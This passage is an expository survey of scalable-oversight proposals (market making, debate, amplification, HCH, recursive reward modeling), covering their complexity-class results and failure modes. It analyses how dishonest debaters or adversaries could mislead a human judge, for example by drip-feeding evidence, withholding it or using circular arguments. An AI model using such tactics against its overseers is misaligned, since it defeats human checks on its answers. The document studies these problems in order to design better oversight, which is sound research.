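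Hubinger mentions one other mismatch, that training runs for a limited number of rounds and may stop before the predictions settle.

A more important difference seems to be what the market settles on. An ordinary prediction market pays out according to a fact, so a trader profits by knowing the fact. In market making, the payoff depends on H's opinion, so the adversary can profit from a false argument too. Gho and colleagues describe their language-model version more like an ordinary market: its traders, unlike Hubinger's adversary, buy and sell according to their beliefs about the question, and the price should converge to a shared belief about the truth.

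### Paying a liar for each change of mind

While working on market making, Hubinger found that it resembled an older idea from Katja Grace, whose discussions with Christiano also contributed to *Adversarial collaboration*. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Grace considers a buyer who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether open borders would destroy America. An expert has a lot of evidence but isn't trustworthy. The buyer can confirm that each piece of evidence is real but cannot tell what the expert has left out, so the expert could make a case for either answer.

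Grace's solution is to pay the expert every time the buyer changes their mind within a set period. If the buyer were about to finish with the wrong answer, the expert could earn one more payment by showing the remaining evidence. The most profitable strategy should therefore leave the buyer with the correct conclusion, though perhaps without all the evidence. The method requires only that the buyer has some chance of changing their mind after seeing everything. Grace thinks it works even for questions about what one ought to do, and that the expert doesn't have to share or understand the buyer's values.

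The buyer could cheat by privately accepting the evidence and refusing to admit a change of mind. Grace suggests that the buyer commit in advance to act, or to bet, on their official belief. Market making largely avoids this problem, because the adversary's reward comes mostly from changes in M's predictions, which the training program can read directly. But the adversary in market making can offer H a false argument, whereas Grace's buyer is protected by seeing only real evidence.

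According to Hubinger, Christiano eventually judged Grace's idea untenable, because a far-sighted liar would split the information into arbitrarily small pieces to collect the most money. An example adapted from another of Shah's comments illustrates the problem. Suppose an expert knows that 100 coins landed 53 heads and 47 tails, and the question is whether more than half were heads. The buyer counts each unseen coin as half a head, so the buyer first estimates 50 heads and answers no.

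An expert who reveals all the coins together changes the buyer's estimate once. An expert who alternates heads and tails moves the estimate up to 50.5 and back to 50 repeatedly, and collects 95 payments. The buyer overpays but still ends up with the right answer. The outcome is worse if the period allows only 20 coins. The expert then earns the most, 20 payments, by alternating until time runs out. The buyer has seen ten heads and ten tails by that point, and wrongly concludes that the answer is no.

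Market making rewards the adversary for how much it changes the estimate, so keeping the estimate around 50% earns nothing extra by itself. But the adversary can still gain by revealing evidence in small pieces. Revealing the 100 coins one at a time moves the estimate by half a head each time, for a total movement of 50, while revealing them all together moves it only from 50 to 53. A myopic adversary, which maximizes only its reward for the current step, would instead show all the heads at once, since they move the estimate furthest, and then all the tails. Hubinger regards the need for such myopia as an advantage, partly because other schemes also need some form of it.

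Christiano addressed a related problem in *Adversarial collaboration*. A team that may revise its plan after a rejection could gain by having its original plan rejected, so he recommends bringing in a new team A for each round. A myopic adversary behaves like a team that works for only one round.

### Hybrids of amplification and debate

In *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020), Hubinger proposed a way to train on both amplification and debate instead of converting one into the other. Some forms of amplification add a reinforcement learning objective to help guide training, and debate already has one. The debaters in Hubinger's scheme are copies of Amp(M), the human with access to the model M, rather than copies of M alone.

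1. Training draws a question, and Amp(M) gives an argument that includes an answer. A record of how Amp(M) arrived at the argument joins the transcript, so that later participants can inspect it.
2. Amp(M) decides whether the argument is a sufficient answer. If it isn't, Amp(M) gives another argument for the opposite side, and so on.
3. Once an argument is sufficient, Amp(M) decides whether the even-numbered or the odd-numbered arguments were more helpful.
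4. M learns from the result of the debate and also from imitation, through a loss that measures how far its own answer to each question is from Amp(M)'s. A further penalty, which Amp(M) calculates, discourages catastrophic behavior.

Consulting a human at every step would take a lot of human time, so a separate rule determines when doing so is worthwhile. M answers alone the rest of the time.

The simplest way to combine the two main signals is a weighted sum. With w as the weight on imitation, and leaving the penalty aside,

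Loss = w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (debate loss),

where the debate loss is the negative of the reward for winning. The weights can change as training proceeds. If the debate term decays to zero, training ends as pure imitative amplification, with HCH as its limit. If the imitation term decays to zero, it ends as debate. Hubinger also considers maximizing the debate reward on condition that imitation stays above some standard, and making the imitation loss part of the reward.

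The length of the debate also controls how closely the scheme resembles ordinary debate, with longer debates bringing it closer. If Amp(M) always accepts the first argument, no opposing case appears and only imitation is left. Hubinger likes this because the scheme would use amplification where it gives good answers and debate where it does not. This requires Amp(M) to recognize a bad first answer, and that judgment may be unreliable on hard questions.

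At w = 1 the match with imitative amplification is exact, because only the imitation loss remains. The match with debate at w = 0 is less certain. In the comments, Shah objects that each debater now contains a human who isn't trying to win. Shah gives the example of a model that advises someone on rock-paper-scissors, where the person plays rock a third of the time when the model recommends paper. The best strategy is to play each move equally often, so the model should recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. The reward for winning pushes the model towards this uneven advice, while the imitation loss pushes it to copy the even mixture that the person ends up playing.

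Hubinger replies that he is not very worried about the difference, since he mainly wants the scheme to end as amplification. He also expects M and Amp(M) to become nearly identical in the limit in most cases, which would recover ordinary debate when the imitation term decays. Another commenter notes that a weak M might never produce an argument that Amp(M) accepts, so the debate would not end. The same commenter doubts that the reward teaches the two sides to oppose each other. If one correct answer convinces the judge, M may learn to give it on both odd and even turns. This behavior may be harmless, since Irving and colleagues also allow both debaters to give the same answer.

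In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, sketches a variant that applies amplification to the judge instead. A judge who needs help with a claim can open a separate debate about it and use the outcome to help judge the original debate. Training could proceed in generations, with each generation's judge able to use the previous generation's debate system. This resembles recursive reward modeling, where each agent helps the user evaluate its successor.

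In the vacation example, the judge could open a sub-debate about how long an expedited passport takes. Its debaters win or lose on the passport question alone, so they gain nothing by favoring Alaska or Bali. Each subanswer is again judged on its own merits, as in Christiano's version of amplification. The main debaters can still tell the judge which claim deserves a sub-debate, so the variant could keep debate's ability to find buried errors while using subanswers from models with no stake in the main verdict.

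Demski offers this only as a possible extension, in case debate with an ordinary judge cannot answer hard enough questions, and says the training procedure would need further safety arguments. The sketch doesn't show that this kind of debate is equivalent to amplification. A judge who relies on the previous generation's debates inherits their mistakes, and a sub-debate gives a true answer only if debate already works on the smaller question.

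## What complexity proofs say each scheme could answer

Complexity theory offers a way to estimate how far each scheme could extend its judge's abilities if training worked perfectly. It sorts yes-or-no problems into classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with n, the length of the question. Irving and colleagues applied this method to debate in 2018, and Hubinger extended it to the other schemes in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020).

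Polynomial growth is growth no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, eventually overtakes every such power. The proofs use six classes:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
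- EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.
- NEXP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time, so the proof may be exponentially long.
- R contains the decidable problems, which some algorithm always solves eventually, with no limit on time or memory.

Each class contains the ones listed before it. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P. Most expect PSPACE to be larger than P, and EXP to be larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved either.

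Nobody can say which complexity class a human judge belongs to, so the proofs replace the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H. A proof can use a different H for each problem. The proofs assume that the models have unlimited computing power and that training finds their best possible behavior. Hubinger also lets H query the models during training. In his terms, a scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, H has some strategy under which every optimal model answers correctly. H does not have to be able to confirm the answer.

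### Why debate reaches PSPACE

H can solve only problems in P when it answers alone. If one model proposes an answer with supporting evidence and H checks it, they can solve problems in NP. Irving and colleagues compare the first case to supervised learning and the second to reinforcement learning.

Suppose a second model may reply. Alice, who argues for yes, now wins if there is a statement x such that, for every reply y that Bob could make, H decides in her favor. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", so that Alice can win a longer debate about a question q if

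there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = yes.

Debate with a fixed number of turns can solve the problems in one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts at NP and lies within PSPACE. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the input size n, debate reaches all of PSPACE, because by a standard theorem every PSPACE problem can be restated as a quantified Boolean formula. Alice chooses a value for each "there exists" variable x, and Bob chooses a value for each "for all" variable y. With optimal play, Alice wins exactly when the formula is true.

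Debate in this form cannot answer questions outside PSPACE, because a program could find the winner by searching the tree of possible debates one path at a time. This search might take exponential time but needs only polynomial memory.

One example in the 2018 paper is a simulation with an exponential number of steps. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the state of a simulated physical system after 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps. Alice states what the system looks like at the end and at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains an error. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 20 halvings, they disagree about a single step, which H can check. A simulation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would need only 100 halvings. The protocol requires a simulation without randomness, and the debaters must know the state at every point they mention, which could take them exponential time to compute.

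### The revised list

Hubinger's first list, from July 16, 2020, put market making in EXP and the basic forms of amplification and recursive reward modeling in PSPACE. The result for recursive reward modeling improved on that of Leike and colleagues, whose proof reached only NP. A commenter then sketched a proof that amplification also reaches EXP. Hubinger, who had been working on a similar proof, published his version six days after the first list. The table gives the revised list, with a row for NP added from the 2018 debate paper.

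| Class | Schemes with a proof that they reach it |
|---|---|
| P | Imitation of the unaided judge |
| NP | One model proposes an answer and the judge checks it |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Imitative amplification with weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modeling, market making |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Imitative amplification with strong HCH, market making with pointers |

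Hubinger's own results are lower bounds, so a scheme may be more powerful than its row suggests, and the four schemes in the EXP row may not be equally powerful. The comparison between these four and basic debate is firmer because PSPACE is also an upper bound for debate, but it still depends on the unproved belief that EXP is larger than PSPACE. Hubinger is reasonably confident in his proofs, but describes himself as "not a complexity theorist".

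In weak HCH, the humans in the tree pass each other ordinary text, which the recipient must be able to read in full. In strong HCH, their messages can also contain pointers to other texts of any length, and the recipient opens only the parts they need.

Cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed for debate in 2020, lets a debater question separate copies of the opponent, none of which sees what the others were asked or answered. Suppose Alice claims that a map of 2¹⁰⁰ countries can be colored with three colors so that no two neighbors share one. In an ordinary debate, Bob could ask for the color of one country and then of its neighbor, and Alice could choose the second color to fit the first. Under cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice about the first country and another about its neighbor. Alice can be sure of passing every such test only if she has a valid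 coloring of the whole map. This in effect commits her to an exponentially large answer, though the judge needs to see the colors of only two countries.

### How weak HCH reaches EXP

The proof for weak HCH has H simulate a Turing machine, a formal model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed set of internal states, some of which mean that it has finished with a yes or a no. For any problem in EXP, some Turing machine finds the answer within an exponential number of steps. Let f(n) be a limit on that number, which H can calculate from the length of the question. H then follows this strategy:

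1. For the original question, H asks M which state the machine is in at time f(n), by when it must have finished. H answers yes or no accordingly.
2. For a question about the machine's state at time i and the symbol under its head, H asks M for the same two facts at time i − 1, and for the symbols in the cells on either side. H applies the machine's rule once and gives the result.
3. For a question about a cell some distance from the head at time i, H asks M for the state and the head's symbol at time i − 1, and works out which way the head moved. H then asks M what that cell contained at time i − 1, unless the machine has just overwritten it, in which case H works out the new symbol.
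4. For a question about time 0, H answers directly, because it knows how the machine starts.

Each of these jobs is quick. The times may be enormous, but H can still write them compactly. For example, 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits.

At the optimum, M = Amp(M), so M answers every question as H would with M's help. M's answers about time 0 are right because H produces them without help. If M is right about time i − 1, then H, with M's help, is right about time i, and so is M. By induction, M is right about every time up to f(n), and so about the original question.

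Hubinger's earlier proof had H pass the whole tape along in each question. This worked only for machines that use a polynomial amount of tape, so the proof reached only PSPACE. Asking about one cell at a time removes that restriction. With pointers, H can again pass the whole tape along, without copying it. The strategy then needs no limit on the machine's running time either, so strong HCH reaches R.

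Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling get the same result if H scores each answer by its distance from the answer H would have given. In market making, H accepts only arguments that correctly apply the machine's rule to M's predictions about earlier times. If any of M's predictions were wrong, the adversary could profit by showing the correct one, so if no adversary can exploit M, all its predictions must be right.

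Amplification's extra power over debate comes from trusting M over an exponentially long chain of answers. In a debate about the simulation, H sees one short path and checks its last step. In amplification, M's answer about time 2¹⁰⁰ is right only if its answers about all the earlier times are right, and nobody reviews the whole chain. This doesn't matter if M is exactly optimal, but small departures from the optimum can matter. Suppose M goes wrong on average once in a million steps and no error corrects itself. The chance of a correct answer is then about 35% after 2²⁰ steps and practically zero after 2³⁰ steps, or about a billion.

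A commenter under *AI safety via market making* worried about an early version of the argument that if M is right only some of the time, longer chains are more likely to contain a mistake, and training may no longer reward the correct answer. The same commenter thought that debate could also reach R under an equally strong assumption, that the debaters already correctly answer every question with a smaller debate tree. Hubinger replied that he doesn't have to assume M is correct on smaller questions, because that is a step in a proof by induction. He had tried a similar induction for debate, but it failed because it covers only trees that H can judge, which must be of polynomial length.

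### The eight-number sum and the NP objection

Before Hubinger published the list, Shah had argued that market making corresponds only to NP. Shah reasoned that H has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone, so market making can answer a question only if the adversary can find a proof short enough for H to read and check.

In the eight-number example, an argument may add only two numbers. Debate settles the total of 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 by halving the list three times, from eight numbers to four, then two, then one. In market making, if H may not rely on M, the adversary has to bring in every number, which takes seven additions. It can add the four pairs to get 4, 5, 14 and 8, then add these in pairs to get 9 and 22, and finally add those two to get 31. The gap widens quickly for longer lists.

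| Numbers in the list | Halvings in debate | Additions in market making if H may not rely on M | Additions in market making if H may rely on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 | 1 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 1 |

Shah concluded that market making is less competitive than debate because it can answer fewer questions with transcripts of the same length, and it takes more resources to train if the transcripts are long enough to make up the difference.

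The last column comes from Hubinger's reply. H should accept only two kinds of argument. For a list with one number, the adversary may point to that number. For a longer list, it may cite M's predictions for the two halves and add them. M has to be right about single numbers, because otherwise the adversary could earn reward by correcting it. Since H can check the addition, M then has to be right about pairs, then lists of four, and finally the full list. A fully trained M would therefore predict 31 before the adversary makes any argument.

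Counting only the single addition leaves out the work of training M on the shorter lists. M can reliably answer 31 only if it also correctly answers 14 smaller questions, about eight single numbers, four pairs and two lists of four.

Shah mainly worried that this reply would have H trust M on questions that H cannot verify. M is often wrong during training, so the adversary could cite a wrong prediction, and H would give feedback as if it were right. Summing a list avoids the problem because every question depends on shorter lists, down to single numbers. For most other questions, it is unclear what the simpler case would be, and M's answers might support one another in a circle.

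Hubinger answered that if a bad argument convinces H for a while, another argument should be able to undo the effect. Shah pointed out that this works only if all the arguments needed fit into the transcript, which is why he had chosen NP. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite M's prediction about whether a given argument should convince H. That keeps the transcript short, but H again has to trust M. Shah accepted that if H may trust M, and training doesn't break, then market making can in the limit solve any computable problem. So the two agree about the mathematics, and whether the answer is NP or R depends on whether training can produce an M that deserves H's trust.

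Debate also requires the judge to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the question and transcript the judge has to read. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice and checks only that step. In the eight-number example, Alice would write out all seven additions, Bob would need three bits to pick one, and the judge would check a single sum. The transcript contains the same additions as in market making, but the judge can skip six of them because Bob has a reason to find any mistake.

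For a calculation with 2²⁰ elementary logical steps, the judge reads at most 23 bits: 20 to find the disputed step and 3 to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Their debaters again have unlimited computing power, and Alice may have to write a transcript far longer than the part the judge reads.

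### Models that fall short of the optimum

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, commented under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* that the results might count against the schemes. He argued that no physical machine can implement the schemes' optima, because they would solve problems outside P and no physical machine can do that. If he is right, the existing arguments for the schemes' safety, which describe behavior at the optimum, don't establish that the models people could actually train would be safe.

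One commenter replied that Filan's argument depends on the assumption that PSPACE is larger than P. The argument no longer needs this assumption for the schemes that the revised list places in EXP, because EXP is known to be larger than P. Another commenter objected that ordinary computers can solve small instances of problems outside P. Filan meant machines that could solve such problems in practice at any size.

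Shah objected that Filan took the classes too literally, since P stands in for whatever the judge can do unaided. On that reading, Filan's first premise means that nobody can build a machine that solves problems the judge cannot solve, which is much less plausible. Shah also doubted that P describes people well, because complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with problem size, whereas a person runs out of time at some particular size. He can solve small examples of one of the hardest problems in NP, but he can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P.

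P also differs from human ability because a problem is in P if a fast algorithm for it exists, even if nobody has found one. As another commenter pointed out, engineers may lack a good method for estimating a wind turbine's efficiency because nobody has written it yet. The proofs similarly require only that a suitable strategy for H exists. That strategy is obvious for summing a list, but for designing a city's transit system, somebody would have to find a way of judging the arguments that leads to the right design, and the proofs don't show how to find it.

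Shah therefore reads the results as analogies for how a scheme could make a judge more capable, and he finds Hubinger's proofs less convincing in that role than the original proof for debate. Hubinger's proofs work by simulating Turing machines, and Shah does not expect any of the schemes to work that way in practice. The debate proof works by narrowing a disagreement down to one point, which is roughly why people expect debate to reward honesty. Irving and colleagues also call their results analogies, and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The results give them hope that debate will be limited by the strength of the models and people's ability to train them, rather than by the judge.

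Hubinger accepted most of this. He regards the proofs as something like analogies for the schemes' theoretical power, and he agreed with Filan that arguments about the optimum don't automatically apply to real models. He concluded that researchers also need guarantees that hold away from the optimum. Later work on debate moves in this direction. For example, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) requires that the honest debater be able to win with limited computing power.

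### Treating human judgment as an oracle

Debate would need only one debater if its only goal were to solve PSPACE problems. In 1990, computer scientists proved that one powerful "prover" can convince a polynomial-time "verifier" of the answer to any PSPACE problem by answering the verifier's questions. Geoffrey Irving argues that this result is of little use for supervising AI with human judges, because of how its proof works.

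The proof turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas also accept other numbers, such as 5. The prover makes claims about the resulting polynomials, and the verifier checks them at randomly chosen numbers, where a false claim will almost certainly fail. This requires the verifier to write out the whole problem as formulas, and nobody can write out a person's judgment this way. A person can assess an argument assuming that some claim in it is true or false, but not assuming that the claim has a truth value of 5.

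Complexity theorists represent such a black box as an oracle, which answers any question in one step without revealing how. A proof "relativizes" if its result still holds when everyone involved can consult the same oracle. In a June 2025 post on why debate needs relativization, Irving proposed as a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The single-prover result does not relativize, because with a randomly chosen oracle, an interactive proof with one prover almost certainly cannot handle every problem that is solvable with polynomial memory and the same oracle.

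Debate's proof still works when H has an oracle, because it doesn't depend on how the judge works internally. After the debaters make their statements, H can consult the oracle to decide who won. The same is true at higher levels. The classical proof for NEXP uses two provers who may cooperate but cannot communicate, and it relies on the same kind of arithmetic. Debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP without that arithmetic, but it needs the stronger assumption that the two debaters compete and play optimally. Pointers let competing debaters go beyond NEXP, but Irving calls that construction very silly, since no real computer has unlimited internal memory.

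Irving has similar doubts about the entry for market making with pointers. He suspects that R will turn out to be the wrong class once researchers account for practical obstacles, such as limited human data, though he has no formal version of this argument. He also notes that a polynomial-time algorithm is an imperfect model of a human judge. A debater who is losing may risk a lie in the hope that a human judge will miss it. A deterministic algorithm always reacts to the same lie in the same way, so the model can't represent such gambles. Irving still considers the classes useful because people are unreliable judges and, other things being equal, a scheme that reaches a higher class should give them more help in noticing problems.

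Relativization is only a minimum requirement. An oracle can represent the limits of human intuition, but it does not represent a model's own intuitions, which the model may be unable to explain. If the judge is not a person but, for example, a program that checks formal proofs, methods that don't relativize may work well.

Some models of debate already included such an oracle before Irving's post. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* used one in 2023, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that including an oracle makes it possible to state how many human judgments a debate needs. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the question to be settled is typically a large tree of smaller questions, with human judgments at the ends of its branches. Working through the whole tree would be impractical, and debate is a way to skip most of it.

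More recent work suggests that one prover is sometimes enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) argues that debate's need for two equally capable models, one of them truthful, may be unrealistic. It gives single-prover methods that do relativize when either the oracle is a low-degree polynomial or the final answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The second condition could suit a question that depends on many small judgments, such as whether a long report is mostly accurate, but not the vacation debate, where one wrong answer about the passport could change the destination.

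## What each scheme settles on if training succeeds

The complexity proofs assume that training finds the best-scoring model. That model's answers depend on the scheme, and some schemes may have trouble reaching their best-scoring model even with unlimited data and computing power.

### Four targets

Imitative amplification has the clearest target. M copies the assisted human, and at the fixed point, M = Amp(M), it gives the answers that HCH, a tree of people, would give. Beth Barnes explains on the podcast AXRP (2021) that each new model imitates a person who consults the previous model, so each round makes the imitated tree one level deeper. Hubinger sees it as an advantage that the tree contains only people, because the designers can choose them and control what they do.

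The target of debate is a minimax strategy, which gives a debater the best result it can guarantee against any opponent. If v(a, b) is the probability that the judge picks the first agent when the agents follow strategies a and b, the first agent's target is the strategy a that achieves

max over a of (min over b of v(a, b)).

The first agent in a debate defends whichever answer is hardest to beat. According to *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, this answer will be honest when the judge prefers honesty to each dishonest strategy more than half the time. An honest debater can then guarantee at least an even chance of winning, and a dishonest one cannot. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is honest. The judge's rulings when both debaters lie don't affect the optimum, but they may affect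 training, because an untrained model may produce many such debates.

In market making, M's target is the opinion H would hold after hearing every argument the adversary could offer. Hubinger compares it to a reflective equilibrium, an opinion that no further argument would change.

Recursive reward modeling is meant to produce the policy that assisted evaluators score highest. Unrolling the training gives a tree like HCH's, but with models between the people. The latest model maximizes a reward learned from H, who consults an earlier model. That earlier model maximizes a reward learned from H consulting a still earlier model, and so on. Hubinger finds it hard to say what this tree would do, because the limit of even a single round of reward modeling is unknown.

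These targets can differ even for a yes-or-no question. Suppose a well-informed judge would say yes 70% of the time. A perfect imitator would also say yes 70% of the time, and M in market making would output 0.70. A debater, or an agent trained on approval, would always say yes because yes wins more often, so the user couldn't tell from the answer that the question was close.

### When all four agree

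Combining the separate arguments for the four schemes gives a set of conditions that is enough to make them all produce the same answer:

- The question has one right answer, and a finite tree of subquestions leads to it. Every subquestion is simpler than the question above it, and the judge can answer the simplest ones alone.
- The judge can find this tree, combines correct subanswers correctly, and rejects any answer that does not follow from them.
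- The models can find the tree too, and have already learned to answer the smaller questions in it.
- In market making, the judge may rely on M's predictions about smaller questions, or else the whole tree fits into the transcript.
- In recursive reward modeling, the right answer scores higher than any other, and the reward model has learned the scores without error.

The eight-number sum meets all of these conditions, so every scheme should settle on 31. Some schemes do not require all of the conditions. In debate, for example, the judge does not have to find the tree.

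The transit example fails the first condition, because the best design depends on how much disruption the city should accept for a faster line. HCH's answer would reflect the trade-off that the people in the tree make as they combine subanswers, while market making's answer would reflect the trade-off that H accepts after hearing the arguments about it. These trade-offs could differ.

### Answers that support one another

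The condition that subquestions get simpler is easy to violate. Rohin Shah gives an example in the comments under *AI safety via market making*. In HCH, a person low in the tree may see only the question they receive, not the reason for it.

1. The first person has to answer "What is 100 + 100?" and asks a second person, "What is 2 × 100?"
2. The second person asks a third, "What is 100 + 100?"
3. The third person has no budget left for further questions and answers 150.

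The 150 then passes back up to the top. A larger budget only makes the chain longer, as long as everyone keeps splitting the question the same way.

The same loop gives imitative amplification many fixed points. Let a be M's answer to "100 + 100" and b its answer to "2 × 100". If H answers each question by asking M the other, M copies H perfectly whenever

a = b.

The correct value, 200, satisfies this equation, but so do 150 and every other number. The training loss is zero for all of them, so a model that starts with 150 for both questions stays there. Hubinger agrees that HCH can have several fixed points in such cases, and that whatever selects among them could strongly influence the final answer.

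The trouble does not require a question to come up twice. Suppose H finds n + n by asking for (n + 1) + (n + 1) and subtracting 2. Each step is valid, but the chain never ends. M matches H whenever M(n) = M(n + 1) − 2, and the solutions include

M(n) = 2n + c, for any constant c.

With c = 0 every answer is right, while c = −50 again makes 100 + 100 equal 150.

Both problems disappear if every question has a size, measured in whole numbers, and H may only ask about questions of a smaller size. This rule leaves only one fixed point, provided H always responds to the same help in the same way. If there were two, there would be a smallest question on which they disagreed. They would agree on all of its subquestions, so H would get the same help in both cases and give the same answer, which contradicts the disagreement. The one fixed point can still be wrong, since M will learn to add badly if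 H adds badly.

Market making can go wrong in a similar way when the adversary cites M's predictions. Shah's example uses two false equations, 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8. The adversary can defend the first by citing M's prediction that 2 + 5 is 8, and the second by citing M's prediction that 8 − 5 is 2. Moving the 5 to the other side is valid algebra, so a judge who can check only the algebra accepts both arguments. Shah asks readers to imagine much longer equations, where a judge could not check the totals.

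Shah is unsure how much this matters in practice, because a true claim usually has many arguments for it, and M is unlikely to be wrong about all of them in a way that supports the same false answer. He and Hubinger both wanted to see experiments. Another commenter expects H to prefer arguments that start from simpler cases. If the last number in a list is 12 and M predicts that the rest add up to 143, the adversary can argue that the total is 155. A judge who knows that a half-trained M is more reliable on shorter lists should trust this argument more than a subtraction from a longer list, so correct answers would spread from short lists to long ones. The commenter accepts that this is less natural outside arithmetic.

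Hubinger believes that, in theory, H could find ever-simpler subquestions for any claim a computer could settle. Shah replies that H won't manage this in practice, and compares Hubinger's view to saying that H could in theory write down a perfect reward.

Recursive reward modeling should avoid loops if its agents are separate models trained in order, because each agent's evaluation then depends only on earlier agents. This protection is weaker if one model plays all the agents and they train together, because its mistakes as an assistant can affect its own evaluation.

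### Paying to pursue a claim

A debate judge sees a whole line of argument, so a debater can point out that the opponent has returned to a starting claim. Shah counts this as an advantage over amplification and market making. This advantage disappears when the loop is longer than the transcript. In that case, he hopes the debate will end in a stalemate instead of a win for the circular argument, or that a debater can win by saying early on that the time allowed is too short to settle the question. He also hopes fairly short debates can settle most questions people care about.

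In the debate rules of Barnes and colleagues, each new round focuses on one disputed objection, and the number of rounds has a fixed limit. Barnes proposes that a debater give up some of its score to pursue a statement further, and that the judge not trust a disputed claim by default.

Suppose a debater gets 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss, and −0.1 for each further step it takes. An honest debater whose claim is three steps away from something the judge can check loses 0.3 on those steps, wins, and ends with 0.7. A debater with a circular argument can take ten steps, reach the limit with nothing for the judge to check, and end with −2. If it refuses to take those steps, its claim remains unsupported and the judge ignores it. The honest debater only needs to state a different answer and let its opponent lose points, without having to expose the circle.

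According to Barnes, an argument that never ends also loses to an answer with a finite argument and draws with an answer that has no support. The per-step penalty therefore does not settle questions for which neither side has a finite argument. It also limits how deep an honest debater will go. At 0.1 points per step, a debater who defends a true claim over 25 steps loses 2.5 points, which is more than the 2-point difference between winning and losing.

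If the points a player loses don't all go to the opponent, the game is no longer zero-sum and can have both good and bad equilibria. In Abram Demski's variant in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, for example, a player who convincingly refutes the previous argument gains 1 point after that turn, and the other player loses 2. If both players are honest, neither gains by changing strategy, because a player would lose 2 points at the next turn for a false objection and none for conceding.

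But honesty may not be the only equilibrium if every argument has some false objection that the judge can find convincing, at least at first. A player who doubts the opponent's honesty may concede immediately to avoid further losses. Honest players also concede immediately when they have no true objection, so a quick concession doesn't show which equilibrium training has reached. Demski considers finding the honest equilibrium a challenge for any training procedure. After a discussion with Shah in the comments, he also accepted that he had not given much of an argument for preferring this scoring to zero-sum scoring.

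### The adversary who shows one coin at a time

Shah's main doubt about market making is that the true answer may not be stable. In his coin example, M and the adversary can see every coin, but H sees only those the adversary shows, one per argument. Like the buyer in the earlier coin example, H counts each unseen coin as half a head.

Suppose that 530 out of 1,000 coins are heads, and that the adversary shows H a random new coin in each of 20 rounds. Each coin moves H's estimate up or down by half a head. M has access to the true number, 530, but its loss depends on how well it predicts H, who will have seen only 20 coins. On average, 10.6 of these will be heads, and H will count the other 980 coins as 490 heads, so M's best opening prediction is 500.6. Each coin then moves M's prediction by a little under half a head, and the adversary earns almost 10 points in total. If M instead predicted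 530 in every round, the adversary would earn nothing until the end, and M's prediction would be about 30 heads away from H's final estimate.

A longer transcript might not solve the problem. Shah suspects that even if H could see every coin, the adversary would sometimes learn to give no information, because it can earn no reward when M starts with the right answer.

For example, suppose a coin is heads and the adversary may make only one argument. If it shows the coin, H says 1. If it makes no argument, H says ½. When M opens at 1, showing the coin earns the adversary nothing and staying silent earns ½, so it learns to stay silent. M then learns to open at ½, and showing the coin now earns ½. The two can settle only if the adversary shows the coin half the time and M opens at ¾. The adversary then earns ¼ whatever it does, and M's opening prediction is wrong even though M can see the coin.

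Hubinger objected that an adversary who withholds information to keep its reward flowing is not myopic. Shah disagreed, arguing that once M has adapted to an adversary that is sometimes silent, that adversary earns more at every step than one that always tells everything. Hubinger then gave a narrower definition, in which the adversary takes M's current predictions as fixed, chooses the argument that moves them most, and ignores how its own habits affect what M learns. He compared this to causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. He added that an agent that also considers non-causal effects could still be deceptive.

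The narrower definition does not help in the one-coin case with a single argument, since silence is already the better reply to an M that opens at 1. It helps when the adversary has more chances to speak. Suppose that there are always T rounds, and that M has learned to predict H correctly from any point in the exchange. M's opening prediction is then

1 − (½)^(T + 1),

which is 0.75 for one round, 0.875 for two and 0.984 for five. With 1,000 coins and only 20 rounds, it does not help at all. If Hubinger's adversary showed more heads than tails, M would come to expect heads, and showing a tail would earn more. It would therefore end up showing both equally often, and M would open at 500, slightly further from the true number than before.

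Shah accepts that H could follow some strategy that avoids the problem, but doubts that H could find one for every question. He also asks how anyone would train an adversary to be myopic in Hubinger's sense. Hubinger would start with reinforcement learning that rewards each step separately. This creates no incentive to abandon that kind of myopia but doesn't guarantee that the models will have it, so he would also check their internal workings. He says it is "still pretty unknown" whether this would work.

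Shah guesses that in the coin example, M would not learn to report the truth even with unlimited data, model capacity and exploration. This is hard to prove either way, partly because the adversary is not solving a standard optimization problem. It is supposed to optimize only for the current step, but its arguments change the situation it faces in the next one.

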